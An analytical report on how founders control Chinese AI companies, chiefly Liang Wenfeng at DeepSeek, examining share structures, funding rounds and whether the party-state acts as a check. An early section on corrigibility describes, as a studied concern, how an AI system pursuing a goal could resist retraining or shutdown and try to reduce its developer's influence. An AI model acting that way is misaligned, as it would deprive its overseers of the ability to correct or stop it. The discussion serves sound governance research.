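# Founder control of Chinese AI companies and the state as a check on it

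## What a check on an AI company's leader is

Founder control is a founder's power to decide a company's course without the consent of the other owners, even if they supplied most of the money. Several Chinese AI developers are run this way, and some Western founders hold comparable powers. The Chinese case differs because regulators and the Communist Party influence what AI models can output and what companies may do, so a founder who can ignore shareholders may still have to listen to officials. It is an open question whether officials act as a check on the founder or only give the founder more orders to follow.

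DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, is the best-known example. Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, reports that Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the state's main regulator of online content and public AI services. The Chinese Communist Party, which directs the government, stands above the CAC. The Party and the government together are usually called the "party-state".

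### Corrigibility and command

A developer can retrain its model, redirect it to other work or switch it off. Most safety researchers want models to have corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by those entitled to order it. They want this because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed, since the change would stop it from pursuing the original goal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains how an agent might therefore try to reduce its developer's influence. The paper describes a corrigible system as one that cooperates when developers or users step in to correct it.

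Stricter definitions exist. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases one that Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. Under this definition, the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, and it has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any successors it builds must also obey shutdown. Otherwise, it pursues its assigned goal as usual. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with a more general "shutdown request" and ties the agent's duties to specified circumstances.

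These definitions describe how the agent should respond to the button but barely cover who controls it. Soares and colleagues wanted agents to preserve "the programmers' ability" to correct them, but programmers at a company take instructions. So corrigibility, if it works, gives power to whoever commands the developer, because the better a model accepts correction, the more faithfully it carries out that person's wishes.

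One reply is that a corrigible AI need not obey everybody. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. (A principal is someone on whose behalf an agent acts.) This distinction helps against a thief who steals the model or a user who wants a weapon, but much less against the company's lawful head, who is a legitimate principal by any ordinary standard. The paper also notes that the developer, deploying organisation, operator and user may all have claims on an agent, and it treats ranking those claims as partly a governance choice that engineering alone cannot settle.

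Proponents of corrigibility concede the point. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which is about building goals that accept updates, warns that the same openness would let someone redirect an AI from broadly beneficial aims to "limited private interests". It raises the questions of who may make updates, what kinds they may make and through which channels, and mentions voluntary commitments, regulation and oversight bodies as possible safeguards. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), which proposes that developers train only for corrigibility, also calls for careful governance to prevent misuse. The safety of a corrigible model therefore depends partly on the company that owns it, including who can give orders there.

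### Owning, voting and managing

Ownership is a poor guide to who controls a company. In a hypothetical AI company with 1,000 shares, the founder holds 250, a limited partnership holds 700, and an outside fund holds 50 directly. In a limited partnership, investors supply the money and a general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote the partnership's shares. The founder is the general partner here, and so votes 950 of the 1,000 shares.

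If the company pays out 100 million yuan in profit, then before fees the founder's economic interest is worth 25 million, that of the investors in the partnership 70 million and that of the outside fund 5 million. At a shareholders' meeting, however, the founder casts the partnership's 700 votes as well as the 250 from the founder's own shares, and so outvotes the outside fund by 950 to 50. If the investors had bought the same 700 shares directly, they would have received the same payout but could have outvoted the founder by 700 to 250 without the fund's help.

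Managing a company is different from both owning shares and holding votes. The founder may appoint a chief executive who owns no shares but hires the researchers and decides which model to train next. The founder can dismiss that person, so the founder's votes give control in the long run. They may not in the short run, because someone with access to the computers and the model can retrain or copy the model in less time than it takes to call a meeting. Chinese law uses the term "actual controller" for the person who can in fact direct a company, directly or through other entities.

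According to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), every outside investor in DeepSeek's two funding rounds of 2026 except the state's national AI fund put in money without receiving votes. Where investors have accepted such terms, shareholders cannot overrule the founder, so any check on the founder has to come from elsewhere.

### From accountability to five tests

A check here means a person or body, other than the leader, that can see the leader's decisions and stop or reverse them. Political scientists have studied a closely related idea, accountability, for decades, mostly in governments.

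*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain to the forum what he did and why, the forum can question him and judge his answer, and he may face consequences. Each of these parts is necessary. A company that publishes a long safety report is being transparent, but if nobody can question its leader or impose consequences for his answers, Bovens would not call that accountability. Andreas Schedler, in the opening chapter of *The Self-Restraining State*, a 1999 volume on power in new democracies, divides accountability into answerability, the duty to inform and give reasons, and enforcement, the power to punish.

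Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people take part in a big organisation's decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. Founder control nearly eliminates that problem because everyone knows to ask the founder, but it is still difficult to get the founder to answer.

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) separates accountability, which always comes after an act, from checks and balances, which prevent an act by requiring the cooperation of people with different institutional interests. In the United States, the president's veto is part of the checks and balances, while impeachment is a means of accountability. The paper adds that fear of later punishment can also deter an act beforehand. Timing matters more for AI than for most of what the paper discusses, because some decisions about AI are hard to reverse.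 Once a company releases open weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and alter a model, no fine will bring back the copies, so a check on that decision has to come before the release.

This is one reason to prefer the word "check" to "accountability". Another comes from Lindberg, who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of accountability in the literature, and who objects that Bovens's talk of actors and forums makes accountability hard to distinguish from other constraints on power. A check as defined above differs from accountability in that it includes prevention and requires no exchange of reasons. An official who blocks a release without explanation therefore counts as a check.

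*Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* (O'Donnell 1998) sets out conditions for an adequate check. It deals with state agencies that oversee other state agencies, rather than voters who oversee the government. Its conditions, together with those of Bovens and of Grant and Keohane, can be summarized as five questions about any overseer.

1. Can the overseer see the decision? Bovens begins with the duty to inform and asks whether a forum has enough investigative power to uncover abuse. At an AI company the decisions that most need watching may leave no public trace, such as a quiet retraining or private access for a friend.

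2. Can the overseer stop it? O'Donnell wants agencies with legal power that are also willing and able, in fact, to use it. The outside fund in the invented company can read the papers for the meeting and vote against every item, and nothing changes. Help may come from another body: Bovens points out that an ombudsman usually cannot enforce anything and relies on parliament to press the minister.

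3. Does the overseer have separate interests? O'Donnell asks for autonomy in practice as well as on paper. A regulator whose own promotion depends on the company's success could see everything, have every power to intervene, and approve whatever the founder sends over.

4. Do known rules bind the overseer? For Grant and Keohane, accountability presupposes standards that both sides recognise as legitimate. O'Donnell describes the alternative, in which leaders use legal rules as weapons in a power struggle. If an official enforces a rule only against founders who have fallen out of favour, the rule tells the others to stay in favour and very little about how to run a safe company.

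5. Does the overseer answer to someone else? O'Donnell argues that agencies rarely succeed alone and need a network around them, up to and including the high courts. Bovens makes a similar observation about chains of delegation, in which most links are at once forum for the link below and actor before the link above.

This list summarizes these writers' ideas for use on companies. None of them gives the list itself, and it leaves out much of what each wrote. The first two questions carry the most weight, because an overseer that fails either one is not a check. The other three help show whether the overseer restrains power or only competes for it.

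One objection to applying O'Donnell's theory to China is that he was writing about countries with free elections. He held that horizontal accountability depends to a significant degree on elections and the other controls that citizens exercise, and he remarked that authoritarian rulers are under no obligation to obey existing law. Adopting his whole theory would therefore decide the Chinese case before examining it. To avoid this, the five questions are asked about one body and one kind of decision at a time. A regulator might be an effective check on a founder's public releases but not on his research, or the reverse, and only evidence can show which.

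Grant and Keohane also discuss who has the right to check a leader. It could be the people who entrusted the leader with power or the people affected by the leader's actions. Founder control weakens both claims, because the investors agreed to do without votes and the people affected by the company's models never had votes. The obvious remaining candidate is the state, which can act without the founder's agreement.

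### Veto and direction

The state can use its power over a company to veto decisions or to direct what the company must do. Bovens makes a similar distinction when he observes that control includes orders, directives and financial incentives, and that much of it has nothing to do with making people explain themselves. Grant and Keohane contrast agents, whom their principals instruct in advance, with trustees, who use their own judgement within the duties of an office.

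Suppose the invented company from earlier has a regulator. The founder wants to use the company's model to collect damaging information about business rivals, and the regulator acts as a check by finding out and forbidding it. A month later, the regulator orders the company to collect the same sort of information about the regulator's critics, and the founder has no means of refusing. Engineers retrain the model, which doesn't resist because it is corrigible. The regulator is still a check on the founder, but it now also controls the model, and nobody in this example is a check on the regulator.

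An example with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the founder wants some seriously harmful use of the model, and a 10% chance that the regulator does. Assume that these chances are independent, that a regulator with a veto blocks any harmful use it does not want, and that the company follows every order the regulator has the power to give.

| Arrangement | The harmful use goes ahead if | Chance |
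|---|---|---|
| Founder alone | the founder wants it | 10% |
| Regulator has a veto only | both want it | 1% |
| Regulator can direct but has no veto | either wants it | 19% |
| Regulator has a veto and can direct | the regulator wants it | 10% |

The 19% is one minus the chance that neither the founder nor the regulator wants it, 0.9 × 0.9. A veto requires a second consent, which cuts the danger from 10% to 1%. If the regulator can also direct the company, the danger returns to 10%, because the regulator now decides in the founder's place. These figures assume that the two decide independently, which is another form of the third test. If they always want the same things, every row becomes 10% and the veto doesn't reduce the danger. The table also counts only harms. Requiring a second consent will block some good projects too, and Bovens warns that overly rigorous control can make managers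 less enterprising and creative, at least in public agencies.

In practice, the power to reject a company's decisions and the power to direct them overlap. A regulator that rejects nine versions of a model and accepts the tenth has largely determined the tenth's design without issuing an order. Some orders, meanwhile, are harmless or even beneficial. An instruction to repair a dangerous fault directs the company only narrowly, and if a published rule requires the repair, the overseer gains little freedom to pursue its own aims. A power's scope, the rules that govern it and whether anyone can appeal therefore matter more than which of the two kinds it is called.

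China's party-state can block what AI companies do and can also give them orders, through means that include rules on model outputs, shareholdings and pressure on individuals. There are three possible accounts of how this affects founders. The first is that the state constrains them by forbidding certain things and leaving them in charge of the rest. If so, there should be refusals that follow known rules, and founders who otherwise set their own course. The second is that the state replaces them as controller, regardless of who formally owns the shares. In that case, there should be orders about a company's aims, and founders who obey them or lose their position. The third is that state and founder share control in a bargain because each has something the other needs. The evidence for this would be trades, such as money or protection in return for cooperation, and a founder with enough leverage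 to refuse some of what officials ask.

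## How Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek

Judging whether the state restrains Liang Wenfeng requires knowing what he can do without anyone's consent. Much of this is public because Chinese companies must file ownership details with the government, and commercial databases such as Tianyancha and Qichacha republish the filings. DeepSeek says little about its finances, so the filings can also be used to check what investors have told journalists.

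### High-Flyer's money, Liang's shares

Until April 2026, according to the registry, Liang held 1% of DeepSeek's operating company and Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership under his control, held the other 99%. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, held no shares itself, though news reports often treat DeepSeek as its subsidiary. Fan and Li (2026), for example, wrote for Bloomberg in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that High-Flyer owns DeepSeek.

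It is easy to mistake High-Flyer for DeepSeek's parent company. DeepSeek began as High-Flyer's AI unit, according to 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, and for years it had no outside funding and relied on the fund's profits. Liu, in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*, gives the registered owners correctly but still refers to a "parent company". Barboza (2025), in *The Essential Database of Chinese Companies*, used corporate filings to show that Liang held 84% of DeepSeek and 85% of High-Flyer. Liang's partners at the fund, including Zheng Dawei and Xu Jin, were also involved in DeepSeek, and both companies worked from the same building complex in Hangzhou.

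High-Flyer and DeepSeek are sister companies with the same main owner, Liang. High-Flyer owns no DeepSeek shares, so it cannot direct DeepSeek as a parent company could, and a buyer of High-Flyer would not gain control of DeepSeek. As DeepSeek's sole funder, High-Flyer could have stopped funding it, but Liang would have had to make that decision himself because he also controlled High-Flyer.

Job titles are also a poor guide to who controls DeepSeek. DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万* names Pei Tian as its legal representative, the person who acts for a Chinese company in law. Liang, the chief executive and actual controller, can run the company without holding that post.

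### The April increase and the two-thirds rule

In late April 2026, DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Registered capital is a nominal sum that fixes each owner's share, and it can be far smaller than the company's value. Liu reported that Liang supplied the whole increase, which raised his own contribution from 100,000 yuan to 5.1 million and his direct stake from 1% to 34%. Ningbo Cheng'en's stake fell from 99% to 66%, although it sold none of its holding.

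Under Chinese company law, a 34% stake is normally enough to block a limited liability company's most serious decisions. Shareholders in such a company, including DeepSeek, vote in proportion to their capital contributions unless the company's articles provide otherwise. Ordinary resolutions need more than half of the votes, but the Company Law requires at least two thirds to amend the articles, raise or reduce the registered capital, merge, split or dissolve the company, or change its legal form.

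Anyone with more than one third of the votes can therefore block those decisions. In whole percentages, that means at least 34%. If Liang votes 34% against a merger, everyone else together has 66%, just short of the two thirds needed to approve it. Exactly one third would not be enough, because the others could then approve the merger with exactly two thirds.

This suggests that Liang wanted a veto in his own name before outside investors came in, though he has not said so publicly. Less than two weeks earlier, The Information, an American technology news site, had reported that DeepSeek was looking for at least $300 million from investors. Liang already controlled Cheng'en and could win any vote with its shares, but Cheng'en has other partners, and he would keep shares in his own name even if he fell out with them. The veto would have let him block a merger, but he still needed Cheng'en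 to carry one out.

Liu puts Liang's effective ownership after the change at 84.3%, counting his direct shares and his portion of Cheng'en's. That figure probably predates the change, because Barboza had found 84% a year earlier and Liang's total must have risen when he alone bought new shares. If 84.3% was correct before April, Liang owns about 84.1% of Cheng'en, and his economic interest in DeepSeek after the increase was about 89.5% (his direct 34% plus 84.1% of Cheng'en's 66%).

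### The June round

DeepSeek took outside money because its earlier funding no longer covered its costs. According to figures from The Information cited in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026), DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on servers, chips and other AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, compared with about 1.2 billion in all of 2025. Its revenue over those seven months was about 475 million yuan.

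DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June 2026 at about 51 billion yuan. Liang contributed the most, about 20 billion yuan of his own money. The internet company Tencent paid about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates paid about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital paid about 3 billion each, and two smaller firms paid 1.5 billion each. China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund paid about 0.98 billion, less than 2% of the total.

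The terms were unusual. Reuters, relaying The Information, reported that investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, got no votes, and had to keep their stakes for five years. 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026) adds that they did not expect board seats. They got priority access to financial information and a preferential right to invest in later rounds, which 陈 describes as normal in venture deals. Liang's team also insisted on knowing the real identity of the people behind every participating fund.

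The national AI fund kept its voting rights, bought its shares in DeepSeek directly, and could sell them at any time. The state therefore got better terms than Tencent, but only on a very small stake.

Reuters could not verify the report at the time, but registry records later confirmed its main points. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that DeepSeek added two shareholders in July: the national AI fund, with about 0.28%, and a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli. Liang owns 99% of Chengli's general partner, a small company called Hangzhou Chengce.

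Reports differ on DeepSeek's valuation after the round. The Information's sources put it at more than $50 billion, or about 338 billion yuan. Jiang's source put it at about 400 billion yuan, and other Chinese reports give figures from about 330 billion to more than 350 billion. If the fund's 0.98 billion yuan bought 0.28% of the company, the whole company was worth about 350 billion. That makes 400 billion look too high, unless the fund paid less per share than the other investors.

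### The votes after the first round

The most exact account of Liang's control comes from the listing documents of Unitree, a robot maker. In August 2026 Unitree was about to list its shares, and DeepSeek had agreed to buy up to 150 million yuan's worth, so the documents described DeepSeek's owners, using a statement from DeepSeek. According to 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉，梁文锋旗下DeepSeek获战略配售* (2026), the statement said that Liang held 31.0078% of DeepSeek directly and controlled another 68.7129% through Ningbo Cheng'en and Hangzhou Chengli, for a total of 99.7207%.

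The remaining 0.2793% belonged to the national AI fund, the only outside voter.

The statement does not divide the 68.7129% between the two partnerships, but earlier figures allow an estimate. Liang's direct stake had fallen from 34% to 31.0078%, or 91.2% of its previous size. If the new shares diluted Cheng'en in the same proportion, its stake fell from 66% to about 60.19%, leaving about 8.52% for Chengli, the partnership that holds the outside investors' money. Those investors had paid about 30 billion yuan for that stake, and Liang cast Chengli's votes.

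Liang's direct stake was now below one third, so he lost the veto he had acquired about three months earlier, in April. Cheng'en, Chengli and the fund together held 68.99%, enough to carry a two-thirds vote against him, but Liang controls the partnerships Cheng'en and Chengli, so such a vote would have needed his agreement. His power now depended more on the partnerships than on the shares in his own name.

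It is unclear what Liang's 20 billion yuan bought. In July he directly held 31.0078% of the registered capital of about 16.45 million yuan. That is 5.1 million yuan, exactly what he held after April, so he seems to have received no new shares in his own name in June. Chengli's stake doesn't leave room for his money either, because 8.52% of a company worth 350 billion yuan is about 30 billion, the sum that the outside investors paid. The 20 billion may have paid for the April shares. Those made up a third of the company, which would imply a value of 60 billion yuan, close to the $10 billion valuation that journalists were hearing about that month. If so, Liang paid less than a fifth of what Tencent paid per share. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and he may have put the money in some other way.

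### The July pause and the second round

DeepSeek began talks on a second funding round within weeks of closing the first. In July, a transcript of Liang's remarks to investors spread online. In it, he reportedly spoke of DeepSeek's dependence on Nvidia's chips and China's lag behind the United States. Bloomberg did not verify the transcript. A few days later, Fan and Li reported, DeepSeek verbally told some prospective investors that they would not be signing agreements in the coming days as planned. People familiar with the matter said this was partly because the online reports of his remarks had frustrated Liang.

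If those sources are right, Liang stopped a deal worth billions of dollars at least partly because he was annoyed. A strong board would have made him explain that decision. Any investors who objected had no votes, and the new investors had not yet signed anything.

Talks resumed in August. DeepSeek originally sought 50 billion yuan but increased the target twice as demand grew. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek also wanted more money because servers were becoming more expensive and it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst. During the four months of the round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan in China. By the end of October, DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors. Tencent and CATL's group led again, with about 10 billion yuan each.

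The investors had little room to bargain. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reported that some had asked for better terms through the managers of their funds and had mostly heard that nothing was negotiable. They received few documents about the company. DeepSeek vetted the names that fund managers submitted, and it turned down one investor whom several of them had been courting. (Whether officials also screened investors is a separate matter.)

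Demand was so strong that people found ways around the vetting. Firms with an allocation set up special vehicles to let others in, and those investors sometimes did the same. Some intermediaries charged 6% to more than 15% up front and asked for as much as 40% of the excess profits, according to a Financial Times report that 黄 cites. Liang responded by reviewing some of the final investors himself. The vehicles give their owners no votes in DeepSeek, but they make it harder for anyone, including Liang, to know whose money is in the company.

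### How much of the money was the state's

State investors supplied about 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first. Several Chinese outlets repeat this figure, but they do not confirm each other because they are all repeating one report. 智东西 attributes the figure to The Information, whose *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

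The Information's figure for the state's share of the round looks sound when checked separately against the registry, though the result depends on which companies one counts as belonging to the state. 杨 lists what each investor contributed to Hangzhou Chengyan, the new partnership for the second round. China Mobile and CITIC Securities each have 7.65%, an entity with links to China Life has 4.78%, China Telecom has 2.87%, and vehicles tied to the investment bank CICC and the chipmaker SMIC have about 3.5% between them. These stakes add up to roughly 26.5% of the partnership. Including the national AI fund's separate investment of about 1 billion yuan, the total is about 27% of the round.

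However, that is a share of the money raised, not of the company or its votes. The same state investors' economic interest from both rounds is about 5% of DeepSeek. Nearly all of it is in Chengyan, where they have no votes and so no more say than Xiaohongshu, a social media company that also invested.

Yang also heard of at least one state investor that stayed out because its own rules barred it from such a structure. State companies could accept Liang's terms or leave, and several large ones accepted. This is evidence that the party-state has not, so far, been taking over DeepSeek by buying it. It is weaker evidence about the party-state's overall influence, because officials can call Liang into a meeting and may be able to influence him without China Mobile having a vote.

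### Where the votes stand now

DeepSeek registered the second round on 17 November 2026. The figures for that date come from 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). The figures for Cheng'en and Chengli after the first round are the estimates above.

| Holder | Before April 2026 | After the April increase | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang directly | 1% | 34% | 31.0078% | 25.6041% |
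| Ningbo Cheng'en | 99% | 66% | about 60.19% | 49.7020% |
| Hangzhou Chengli (first-round investors) | none | none | about 8.52% | 7.0364% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (second-round investors) | none | none | none | 17.2650% |
| National AI fund | none | none | 0.2793% | 0.3925% |
| All votes under Liang's control | 100% | 100% | 99.7207% | 99.6075% |

The November filing confirms the estimate for Chengli. Registered capital rose from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan, so Chengli's 7.0364% after the increase is equivalent to 8.52% before it.

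Outside investors have paid roughly 136 billion yuan over two funding rounds, but Liang's share of the votes has fallen by less than half a percentage point. He now owns 25.6% of DeepSeek directly and votes another 74% through partnerships.

Liang's small company, Hangzhou Chengce, is also the general partner of Chengyan. 郑 reported that Chengce's share of Chengyan's capital fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the investors came in. Chengyan's capital had been 6,000 yuan, so Chengce's part was about 5,000 yuan, and its new share is consistent with that contribution staying the same. With that contribution, Chengce directs the votes of a 17.265% stake in DeepSeek, for which the investors paid more than 100 billion yuan.

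Liang's economic interest is much smaller than his voting power. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts his direct and indirect ownership at about 67.42%. That matches his direct shares plus 84.1% of Cheng'en's, which supports the above reading of the April figures. The outside investors' partnerships account for about 24.3% of the company and the other partners in Cheng'en for about 7.9%. Tencent reportedly paid about 20 billion yuan over the two rounds, as much as Liang did. On these figures, it has about 4% of DeepSeek and no votes.

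Even if the commercial investors had votes, they could not yet block Liang's decisions. His own shares and Cheng'en's come to 75.3%, well above two thirds, which leaves 24.7% for everyone else. The partnerships for investors matter more for the future, because they let Liang keep selling shares without losing votes. Without them, his share of the votes would fall to two thirds once new shares made up about 11.5% of the company.

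All this assumes that the general partner controls the partnerships, as is normal. A partnership agreement can let investors remove a general partner, usually for serious misconduct. DeepSeek's agreements are not public, and reports on the rounds mention no such clause.

The national AI fund is the only outsider with a vote. The Company Law lets any shareholder of a limited liability company read its articles, its financial reports and the minutes of its shareholders' meetings. The fund can therefore see the decisions that go to a meeting, though a decision to retrain a model or give someone private access to it would probably never get that far. With 0.39% of the votes, the fund cannot block any of these decisions or even demand an extra meeting, which takes a tenth of the votes. A private agreement could give it a veto or a board seat, but the reports mention only its votes and its freedom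 from the lock-up. As a shareholder, the fund therefore fails the second of the five tests, and any power the state has over Liang must come from elsewhere.

The valuation is again slightly uncertain. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives about 615.5 billion yuan after the round. But if the new shares, which amount to 17.43% of the company, cost 105.5 billion yuan, the company would be worth about 605 billion. The difference is too small to affect control.

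### The listing plans and the case for control

Liang used to say that DeepSeek was in no hurry to list its shares. In September 2026 it hired a chief financial officer from the investment firm Hillhouse. It has also hired CITIC Securities, one of its investors, to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) reported in November that DeepSeek was expected to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027.

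If DeepSeek listed, it would have to publish its accounts and main risks, and people with no connection to Liang could buy voting shares. A listing would also end the five-year lock-up early, at least for first-round investors.

A public offering would change much less about who decides. Unitree's offering came to 10% of its enlarged share capital. If DeepSeek sold the same proportion, with one vote per share, Liang would still control about 89.6% of the votes. If the investors' partnerships then transferred their shares to the investors, so that Tencent and the others could vote for themselves, Liang and Cheng'en would have about 67.8%, only just above two thirds. Further share sales could give the other holders a joint veto over major decisions, but Liang would keep the majority needed for ordinary business for a long time.

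黄 argues that the present structure has become a governance problem. The layers of investment vehicles obscure where the money comes from, and when the company lists, public rules will have to replace the private agreements that now govern Liang's relationship with his investors. On this view the listing is partly a way to repair the structure, though 黄 notes that it will not automatically resolve the tension.

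Liang's side says the structure protects long-term research. People close to him told The Information that the five-year lock-up was meant to select investors who were not looking for a quick profit. According to Jiang's source, Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek wanted only to do whatever would make its models more intelligent. The company's record lends this defense some support. Chen writes that many people in the Chinese AI industry attribute the success of R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025, partly to the absence of outside investors who wanted the company to make money.

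That is a good argument for keeping investors from setting the research agenda, but a weaker one for leaving the agenda to a single person. A foundation or trust could also hold the controlling votes and protect research from investors, as OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are supposed to do, and could in principle protect it from the founder too. None of DeepSeek's five registered shareholders is a foundation or trust. Liang has already changed his mind about outside money and apparently about listing the company. Both changes may have been sensible, but nobody could have held him to his earlier position, and nobody can hold him to his promises about research.

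If Liang dies, his 99% of Chengce could pass to his family, along with the votes of both investor partnerships, unless he has arranged something else. Chengce is a limited liability company, and under the Company Law a shareholder's heirs normally inherit his place in such a company unless its articles provide otherwise.

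## Who controls other Chinese AI developers

DeepSeek's structure could let Liang's heirs inherit his control. At MiniMax, a Shanghai developer whose shares trade in Hong Kong, the founder also has more than two thirds of the votes, but most of them would lapse if he died. Founders of other Chinese developers use other means of control, and the state owns shares in several of their companies.

### Extra votes at MiniMax

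MiniMax's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten, an arrangement that Hong Kong's stock exchange calls weighted voting rights. Yan Junjie, the founder, chairman and chief executive, holds most of the Class B shares. According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he had 25.22% of all shares and 71.49% of the votes in April 2026. His co-founder Yun Yeyi, who holds the remaining Class B shares, had another 7.07% of the votes.

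In July, MiniMax sold 35.6 million new Class A shares for about HK$9.4 billion. Yan's stake fell to 22.65% by 21 August, according to MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). Based on the share counts in that document, he has about 746 million of 1,079 million votes, or 69.1%. The sale reduced his share of the votes by less than 2.5 percentage points. MiniMax would have to issue another 413 million Class A shares, more than all the shares it has now, before Yan lost his voting majority, and by then he would own barely 10% of the company.

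Hong Kong's listing rules limit what Yan can do with these votes. Before it listed, MiniMax set out five matters on which every share carries one vote: changing the company's articles, changing the rights of a class of shares, choosing independent directors, choosing auditors, and voluntarily liquidating the company. Yan has only 22.65% of the votes on these matters. But the independent directors hold three of the nine board seats, and his weighted votes can decide who fills the other six.

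Yan's extra votes also end if he dies, leaves the board or transfers the shares, or if the exchange finds him incapacitated or unfit to be a director. If he died, his heirs would have about 19% of the votes, assuming Yun kept hers. Yan had to give the company a binding promise to follow these rules, and any shareholder can enforce it in Hong Kong's courts. Liang has no comparable obligation, at least while DeepSeek remains unlisted.

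Other shareholders can sometimes veto a proposal. In September 2026, MiniMax asked shareholders at a meeting for permission to issue up to 69.8 million more shares, and the rules barred Yan from voting in favour. They also barred Alibaba, which owns 11.36% of MiniMax, from voting on a larger contract for Alibaba's cloud services. The outside shareholders could see and stop both proposals, which met the first two requirements for a check. But while the rules require such votes for share issues and deals with insiders, they do not require one before MiniMax trains a model or publishes its weights.

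### Voting together at Zhipu

Zhipu has no founder with a majority. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing started the company in 2019, and it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its English name is now Z.AI (*Change of the English Name of the Company*). The founders control it through an agreement to vote the same way, which lawyers call acting in concert. Each signatory keeps their own shares.

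According to DIGITIMES, which cited Zhipu's pre-listing filings, co-founder Tang Jie directly owned 7.41% of the company in April 2025. Liu Debing, the chairman, owned 0.26% in his own name but controlled another 17.40% of the votes through a shareholding platform, which holds shares on behalf of several people. Co-founder Li Juanzi, chief executive Zhang Peng and other allies brought the group's total to 36.96%.

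The group had 37%, more than the one third needed to block major decisions, as Liang could with his 34% of DeepSeek. It could not be sure of winning an ordinary vote, because the other shareholders had 63%. The group also depends on its members staying on good terms, or at least keeping to their agreement if they quarrel.

The group's share of the votes has probably fallen since. Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, which lists the largest holders as of January 2026, puts Tang's stake at 6.1%. If new shares diluted the whole group as much as they diluted Tang, it had about 30% of the votes at the listing. This is a rough estimate, because Liu's interest, which etnet's *Company Information* gives as 20.82% on the day of the listing, seems to have grown. Conventus Law reported that Zhipu sold about US$4 billion of new shares in mid-2026. At the company's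 market values that summer, the new shares came to roughly 4% to 6% of the total, which would leave the group with slightly less than 30%.

Even so, the founders may have a veto in practice. Under Chinese company law, only the votes of shareholders who attend the meeting count, so a group with 30% of all votes can block a two-thirds decision whenever attendance is below 90%. In June 2026 Zhipu AI proposed to issue shares in Shanghai as well. This requires a two-thirds vote, which the founders could probably block and the other shareholders certainly could. It also requires approval from the China Securities Regulatory Commission and the Shanghai Stock Exchange, either of which could stop the sale.

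### Offshore companies and contracts

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and StepFun, a developer in Shanghai, have recently restructured their ownership. Each had an offshore holding company, for years the usual way for Chinese start-ups to raise foreign money. In this arrangement, known as a red-chip structure, a Chinese business sets up a company abroad, places its assets under that company through shares or agreements, and then lists the foreign company's shares (CnTechPost, *Chinese AI startup StepFun nears $2.5 billion funding*, 2026).

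A variable interest entity, or VIE, is a company controlled through contracts rather than share ownership. Companies use this structure because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in some industries, including parts of the internet. A founder might own a Beijing company that holds an internet licence, while investors buy shares in a Cayman Islands company. The Cayman company's Chinese subsidiary signs contracts with the Beijing company, which pays its profits to the subsidiary as fees, and the founder promises to vote the Beijing company's shares as the subsidiary directs. The investors get most of the benefits of ownership, but the founder remains the legal owner of the Beijing company. If the founder broke the contracts, the investors would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce an arrangement designed to get around a Chinese restriction.

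Moonshot wanted to list in Hong Kong without giving up its VIE, but abandoned that plan once it was clear that Beijing would not grant an exemption (TNW, *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*). It moved its legal home to mainland China and filed for a listing in September 2026, hoping to raise $3 billion (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*, 2026). The filing was confidential (Osawa, *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*), so it did not reveal how many votes the founder, Yang Zhilin, controls.

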